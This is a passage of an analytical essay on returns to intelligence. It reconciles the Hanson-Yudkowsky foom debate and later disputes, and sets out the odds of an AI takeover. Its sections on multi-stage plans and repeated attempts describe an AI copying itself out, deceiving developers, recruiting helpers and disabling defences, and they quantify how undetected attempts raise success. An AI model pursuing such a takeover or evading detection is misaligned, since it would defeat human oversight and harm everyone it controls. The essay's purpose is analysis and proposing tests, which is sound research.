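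Weisiger's other arguments concern the physical side of war. Spread-out, hidden and well-armed defenders are hard to break through, and even the easiest way past them takes a lot of resources. Hackers can't reliably reach computers that aren't on a network, and Russia's cyberattacks haven't disabled Ukraine. Both sides in that war have countered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. An army that relied on AI would also keep losing machines, so how fast its factories could replace them would limit what it could do.

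Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the opposite view of what AI could do in war. They think a country that alone had a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking, might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The country might develop a cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's power grid and water supply, or sensors that revealed every nuclear submarine. They distinguish between weapons that would let a state defeat others in everything short of nuclear war and a "strategic monopoly", which would also protect that state from nuclear retaliation.

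The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can counter new weapons as fast as AI can invent them. Suppose defenders need two years to develop a defence against each new weapon. If the attacker produces one every five years, it has an uncountered weapon 40% of the time. If it produces one every six months, it has about four uncountered weapons at any moment. Pruet and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. Navies design submarines to serve for decades, but by 2040 they would face a century's worth of progress in detection.

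Hendrycks and colleagues present superweapons as possibilities and don't estimate how long any would take to build. A country would have to manufacture and test such weapons, and Weisiger's point about factories applies to that work too. The conquistador comparison therefore fits best if the leader has had time to turn its ideas into equipment.

Weisiger's strongest argument is that AI wouldn't protect a country from nuclear retaliation. But Pimpale notes that deterrence also requires retaliation to hurt something the attacker cares about. This condition may hold between two countries but fail against a rogue AI, because if its copies ran in the victim's own data centres, there might be no enemy city to threaten. Weisiger also cites the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq. These are a serious warning for a country that wants to govern other people, but less so for an AI that needs only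 their factories and power stations.

Opponents may also strike before the AI is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to a strategic monopoly, by blackmailing insiders, hacking data centres or, in the extreme, bombing them. Pruet and colleagues argue that a lagging country has much more reason to do this if AI's advantages come suddenly rather than gradually. Suppose a project would give its owner an 80% chance of dominance if nobody interfered, but rivals have a 50% chance of disabling it first. The owner's chance is then 40%. A widespread belief that returns to intelligence are very high could therefore lower the chance that anyone achieves dominance, while making war more likely.

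### Plans with several stages and plans with many attempts

A takeover would probably involve several steps. An AI might have to copy itself out of its developer's computers, earn money, recruit help, disable its opponents' defences and then keep control. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones worked, the whole plan has a 59% chance (0.9^5).

This pattern applies when every stage is necessary and the AI gets only one try at each. If it can safely make two independent tries at each stage, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 95% of the time. Dividing a plan into more stages without adjusting the probabilities can also make it look unlikely. An AI that has already deceived its developers and recruited helpers has shown that it is good at deception, so its chance at the next stage may be higher than 90%.

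The opposite pattern applies when a single success is enough. If an AI makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Looking for a flaw in software can work like this, particularly if the AI has its own copy to practise on, because nobody notices the failures and the AI can keep trying until it finds a way in.

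Detection breaks this pattern, because people who notice one failure can prevent the next attempt. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities that can intimidate opponents, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones that work only while secret. A hidden drone swarm, for example, is useless once the police find it. The table shows the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts succeeds if detection ends the whole effort.

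| Chance that people detect a failed attempt | Chance that the AI ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a 10% chance of detection removes most of the benefit of trying repeatedly. Attempts may also not be independent, even if nobody detects them. If a method either always works or never works, and there is a 1% chance that it works, then 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. However, if many different AI systems make the attempts, shutting one down doesn't stop the rest unless people use what they learned from it to improve their defences everywhere. The chance that some AI takes over can therefore be much higher than the chance that any particular one does.

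### Control that nobody seizes

All of this assumes that someone tries to win, but AI systems could also come to control most of the world without a contest, because people keep handing them decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies that start by using AI for emails and administrative tasks, and later let it supervise whole departments and manage supply chains, because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Armies do the same to avoid falling behind their enemies. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but people gradually lose the skills they would need to regain control. Eventually, switching the AI systems off would deprive people of their livelihoods.

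Absolute payoff explains this transfer of control to AI better than win probability, which can't explain it because nobody is fighting. A company hands over a decision when it expects AI to decide more profitably than its managers, even if the improvement is only 1%. Small gains can therefore lead to a very large transfer of control, which stops only where people are still better, insist on deciding for themselves, or make laws that require human decisions.

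The best measure of how much control people have given up to AI is how much they could take back, and what they would lose by doing so. Suppose two cities let AI run their water supply, and AI makes the same share of the decisions in each. One city keeps trained staff who could take over within an hour, while the other has dismissed its staff and would have no water for a month if it took back control. The first city has given up much less control.

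If AI systems resisted an attempt to take control back, there would be a contest, and win probability would be the relevant measure. But by then the AI systems might have far more resources. Suppose they direct 1% of the economy, act together, and use resources ten times as effectively as people do. With m = 1, they would win 9% of the time. If the share they direct doubles every two years, it reaches 64% after 12 years, and their chance of winning rises to 95% without any increase in their intelligence.

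Sotala (2016) likewise notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that has gradually gained a lot of power could later find a way to gain much more at once. An estimate that an AI would lose a contest today is therefore reassuring only if people also keep track of what they are handing over to AI.

People could lose control even if AI systems didn't resist or share a goal. This could happen if thousands of separate systems ran the economy and switching them off would do too much harm, though no agent would have a decisive strategic advantage.

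## How people who disagree about returns talk past each other

Two people can agree on how often an AI would beat its opponents and still disagree about whether returns to intelligence are high, because one judges returns by that win rate and the other by economic growth. Some of the longest arguments about AI are partly about this difference. The best documented is between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

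Hanson and Yudkowsky cleared up one misunderstanding in three comments. Hanson had listed factors that put the best competitor in a market far ahead of the rest, and called a competitor "unfriendly" if it dominated the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's goals, since a very powerful AI might leave people alone. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list. Their disagreement about how much an AI could gain lasted for years, and it was also partly about terms.

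### Sixty doublings or a factor of a million

Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as predicting that a single AI could grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about sixty doublings, far more than most specialists would expect. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected developers to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, the ability to build machines molecule by molecule, and further afterward.

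Twenty and six are estimates of different quantities. Hanson explained that he was counting total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". The world has roughly ten billion people, so on this measure an AI that could take over the world would have to grow from much smaller than one person to about ten billion times as big as one person. Yudkowsky was counting how much the AI improves between the critical point and nanotechnology. The two ranges start and end in different places and use different units, so both figures could be correct for the same AI.

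A few days earlier, Hanson had imagined a series of twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he called "nowhere near enough". But a million is six orders of magnitude, the top of the range that Yudkowsky gave for reaching nanotechnology, so the same gain would be enough by his measure.

Agreeing on units would not have ended the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because they disagreed about how much a unit of an AI's capacity would be worth in a conflict. Suppose an AI starts with the capacity of one person and grows a millionfold, to a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity. In a ratio-form contest with m = 1, it wins about 0.01% of the time if its capacity is no more useful in a conflict than anyone else's. For an even chance of winning, it would need each unit of its capacity to count for 10,000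 of its opponents' units. Hanson's measure does not allow for such an advantage, while Yudkowsky's scenario depends on one, because nanotechnology is supposed to turn a small AI's ideas into powerful machines.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also meant different things by diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that people's visible mistakes show that an AI could go well past the human level before returns diminished. He thought scientists spend so much effort on false leads and silly ideas that correcting this would speed up the thinking in science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without any idea how to make a car.

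Yudkowsky's evidence concerned headroom, or how much improvement is possible, while Hanson was asking about the marginal return, or how much work the next improvement would take. Headroom can be large even if each improvement is harder to reach than the last. Hanson granted that there were probably substantial improvements to find, so they agreed that there was headroom and disagreed about how much work it would take to use it.

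The label "low returns" doesn't fit Hanson very well. He thought past trends gave reason to watch for a change, some time in the next century, to world economic growth 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But he doubted that one project would get far ahead of the others. If an AI's ability comes mostly from a vast stock of knowledge, which he called content, developers can share it and improve together. But if it comes mostly from a few deep insights about design, or architecture, the first project to find them could get far ahead.

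Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a favourite historical case, and the cases differ in what changed. Hanson's was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. But the tools didn't change their users' brains, and Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that could redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky's case was the human victory over chimpanzees, which he credited to better brains. Hanson credited it to culture, which let people accumulate discoveries. The chimpanzee comparison can't separate these explanations, because brains and culture changed together.

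The clearest evidence that Hanson and Yudkowsky still had a real disagreement is in Kaj Sotala's summary of their debate. Hanson gave a probability below 1%, and Yudkowsky one above 10%, that a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. They also disagreed about what would happen if the rise took two years. Hanson said that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

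### Yudkowsky's request for curves

Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more precise in his 2013 report. The return he had in mind was the further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting an improvement in itself. He explained it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that split an atom released more neutrons. If k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. He described three possibilities for AI:

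- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and improvement soon peters out.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole world's growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and one AI improves very quickly, at first by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing the use of more computers.

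To model the fizzle, he supposed that w units of work on an AI produce log(w) units of improvement. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6.908 units to the original 1,000 units of work, the total improvement rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

This kind of return differs from a return in power. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes an AI ten times as capable, and each later round adds half as many factors of ten as the one before. Here k is 0.5, so the process fizzles, but the AI still ends up 100 times as capable as it began. Whether that is enough to defeat anyone depends on the AI's resources and opponents, which k does not measure.

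You can also infer little about speed from k alone. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. According to Yudkowsky, without that delay the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software has a shorter delay between improvements than one that can improve only after somebody builds a new chip factory.

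The shape of the curve also depends on the capability scale, which is a problem for one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. He pointed out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and took this as a sign that returns had not fallen sharply. But this supports his conclusion only if the second step in ability was about as large as the first, and nobody has a scale for measuring either. Yudkowsky called the comparison incredibly oversimplified.

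His proposal had three steps. First, each side would turn its view into curves that relate investment to output, and say which curves past events had already ruled out. Next, someone would put all the curves into a common format and make a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step was to weigh the possibilities and calculate probabilities. He expected an intelligence explosion, but wrote that finding a surprising weakness in his argument would be even more valuable than finding support for it.

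The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, opened a public discussion thread and a private mailing list for technical work on the problem, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*. Later writers took up parts of the proposal but didn't adopt a common measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask under what conditions AI could cause unbounded growth, using economic output as their main outcome. The LessWrong post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* returns to the marginal return on investment in thinking and guesses that it falls steeply near the human level.

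Yudkowsky's next long debate, with Paul Christiano, used another measure, the growth of world output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years, so annual growth would first have to rise from about 3% to 19%. This prediction is clear and easy to check, but it is about total output, and one AI could become dangerous to its operators while world output was still growing at 3%.

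### Has progress sped up?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the sceptic Naam (2026) estimates that AI's ability to improve itself would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now for the process to sustain itself. Yudkowsky had asked for claims like this, which better data could show to be wrong. Naam says such data are badly needed.

The other evidence in this dispute shows why a number isn't enough. Smith reports that Naam sees no sign of faster AI progress, while the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. Both are arguments against an explosion. METR, which evaluates AI models, also finds an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. METR used Anthropic's internal capability index, not the better-known public one, and relied on data that outsiders can't see.

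Suppose companies spend $10 billion on research one year, and a capability index rises by 10 points. The next year they spend $30 billion, and the index rises by 15 points. Annual progress has risen by half, but the cost per point has doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion. One analyst can report acceleration and another diminishing returns while agreeing on all of these figures. Agreeing on an index would also not settle whether AI caused the acceleration.

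"Diminishing returns" has another meaning among people who train large models. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* observes that returns to scale have always diminished, so people use the phrase to mean that results are worse than the known trend predicts. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by a fifth, the error falls from 10% to 8% and then to 6.4%. The second gain is smaller than the first, so returns diminish in the ordinary sense, but the model is on trend. Returns would diminish in the trainers' sense only if the second increase had left the error above 6.4%, at 7% for example.

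### From solved theorems to slow productivity growth

Noah Smith's 2026 Noahpinion essay changes its measure of returns at each step, moving from AI's successes in mathematics to the sluggish economy, and then to the possibility that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

In mathematics, the outcome is whether anyone has solved a problem. One success in a million attempts is enough, and it doesn't depend on factories, customers or regulators. These results show that the total return is large, at least in a field where nearly all the work is thinking.

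Productivity is the economy's output per hour of work, averaged over every task, including those that AI doesn't affect. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 5% of working hours and makes them three times as productive. If people spread the time they save over all their work, productivity rises by 3.4%. If AI made those tasks infinitely productive, it would rise by 5.3%. It would therefore be hard to tell a useful assistant from a perfect one using national statistics. Productivity depends far more on how many tasks AI does, and so on how fast firms adopt it.

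By the third step, the outcome is the quality of a single mind's thinking, and the return being measured is the marginal one. François Chollet's conjecture that people are already close to the best possible learner is about this kind of return, so slow productivity growth is poor evidence for it. The solved theorems are better evidence against a nearby limit, but only in mathematics.

Smith then gives reasons to expect large economic gains even if Chollet is right. One concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No single employee could explain how, because the skill consists of many small tricks that different people know. An AI with cameras and sensors throughout a factory might learn such tricks quickly. Smith also suggests that parts of nature and society follow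 "cloud laws", patterns that an AI could use even though they are too complicated for a person to state.

Smith credits these gains to data handling rather than raw intelligence, but they would count as returns to intelligence under Yudkowsky's broader definition. If an AI discovered a cloud law of politics and used it to win elections, the two would agree that the AI had won, but Smith could call the win a return to data handling and Yudkowsky could call it a return to intelligence.

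The same distinction reconciles two of Smith's statements. Smith's essay says machines may never be as far above people as people are above dogs. In a preface to Naam's essay, Smith writes that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. Both can be true if the first is about raw intelligence and the second is about everything an AI can do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much larger effects. As Smith reports his argument, in every field where people can check AI's answers and let it practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel thinks AI research is such a field, so he expects AI to soon improve itself much faster. This argument is mainly about how quickly capability will rise, so it bears only indirectly on what more capable AI does for the economy.

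Patel is also closer than he may seem to Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes on the other side. Sosin thinks AI does so well at coding and mathematics partly because people can easily check the results, and that most of what matters can't be checked so easily. They agree about the fields that AI has mastered. They would still have to settle how many important tasks people can easily check, and whether AI research is one of them. A survey of actual tasks could help with both.

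*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for large effects into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will rapidly transform the world. Each claim predicts the direction of a change, its speed and its scale. Today's productivity figures are mostly evidence about how fast AI will transform the world, so someone who believes all three claims could accept every figure in Smith's essay.

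### Where the main authors stand

The table classifies the main authors by the four choices behind any claim about returns. "Open" marks a choice that the author leaves open.

| Author | Outcome counted | Scale of capability | Marginal or total | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, in the debate | Total capacity, roughly economic output | Factors of ten in that capacity | Total | Developers go on sharing knowledge |
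| Yudkowsky, in the debate | Reaching nanotechnology, then control | Factors of ten in improvement | Total | Rivals don't copy the AI in time |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 report | Further gains in intelligence | Open | Marginal, over many rounds | Open |
| Naam | Further progress in AI | Test scores and length of tasks | Marginal, over many rounds | Open |
| Amodei | Scientific progress; takeover | Comparison with the best people, plus speed and copies | Marginal for self-improvement, total for takeover | Limits such as slow experiments, which ease with time |
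| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | Closeness to the best possible learner | Marginal | People keep their tools |
| Smith | Solved problems, then productivity | Open | Total, then marginal | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accuracy of forecasts; persuasion | Open | Total above trained people | Available information |
| Barak and Edelman | Success of long-range strategy | Open | Total above people | People have AI tools |
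| Grace | Share of control over the world | Open | Total, for AI somewhat above people | Existing society and its knowledge |
| titotal | Results of chess games | Elo | Total, from amateur to engine | Rules and opponent |
| Kording and Marinescu | Economic output | Output of the intelligence sector | Both | Physical capacity |
| Jones | Speed of research | Machines' productivity at each task | Total | Which tasks machines do |

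Most of these outcomes involve no opponent, so many of the authors could be right whether or not an AI could win a struggle against people. Leaving the scale unspecified weakens claims about marginal returns the most, because changing the scale can reverse them. It matters less to Grace, who only needs to compare what people and a particular AI can achieve.

### Disagreements that survive

Some disputes disappear once both sides say which measure they are using. Hanson's sixty doublings and Yudkowsky's factor of a million are compatible, as are AI's success in mathematics and slow productivity growth. Other disputes are about facts, and better definitions make them easier to see but don't settle them.

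The largest unknown is the exchange rate between intelligence and other resources, which titotal's experiments and the later matches with Leela measured only in chess. Another is how decisive a conflict fought with malware or propaganda would be, because the estimates of decisiveness (m) from historical battles may not apply.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's question about sharing is still open too. How far one project could get ahead depends on how fast others copy it, and researchers can study this by recording how long rivals take to match each new model. They can study detection by running exercises in which one team hides an AI's activity and another looks for it. Neither kind of evidence would show exactly what a far more capable AI could do, but either could show that one side's assumptions are wrong for present systems.

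### Restating a claim so that an opponent could test it

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. If so, "twice as intelligent" means nothing. A claim about returns can survive this objection if it compares two particular systems and doesn't depend on how much more intelligent one of them is. Five steps are enough to put most claims into such a form:

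1. Name an outcome that both sides can observe.
2. Name the systems to compare, and identify them by something other than that outcome.
3. Say whether the claim is about the next improvement or the whole gap.
4. List what stays fixed, including resources, opponents, their tools and the time allowed.
5. Predict a number, and say what result would count against the claim.

Yudkowsky gives "Smart minds build even smarter minds" as the simple version of his argument. A version Hanson could test might go like this. An AI works on its own design, with a fixed set of chips and no human researchers, until it has halved the computing power needed to reach a certain score on a set of hidden tasks. Its successor, with the same chips, halves it again in less time, and the next successor is faster still. If each halving takes longer than the one before, the result counts against an explosion. Computing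 power and time have natural units, so neither side can change the answer by choosing another scale for intelligence.

On the other side, Smith describes the hypothesis "that intelligence itself is subject to diminishing returns". We could turn this into a claim about power by having AI models try to break into a copy of a company's network within a week, against the same defenders with the same tools. For each model, we would find the computing budget at which it succeeds half the time. The sceptic predicts that each new model, trained with ten times as much computing power as the last, will reduce this budget by a smaller factor than the previous model did. If the factor stays the same or grows, the prediction is wrong for this kind of contest.

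The sceptic also has to predict a limit on how far the budget can fall, such as one hundredth of the first model's, because shrinking gains can still multiply into a large one. If the next three models cut the budget by factors of 20, 10 and 5, each gain is smaller than the one before, but the last model can break in with a thousandth of the first model's budget.
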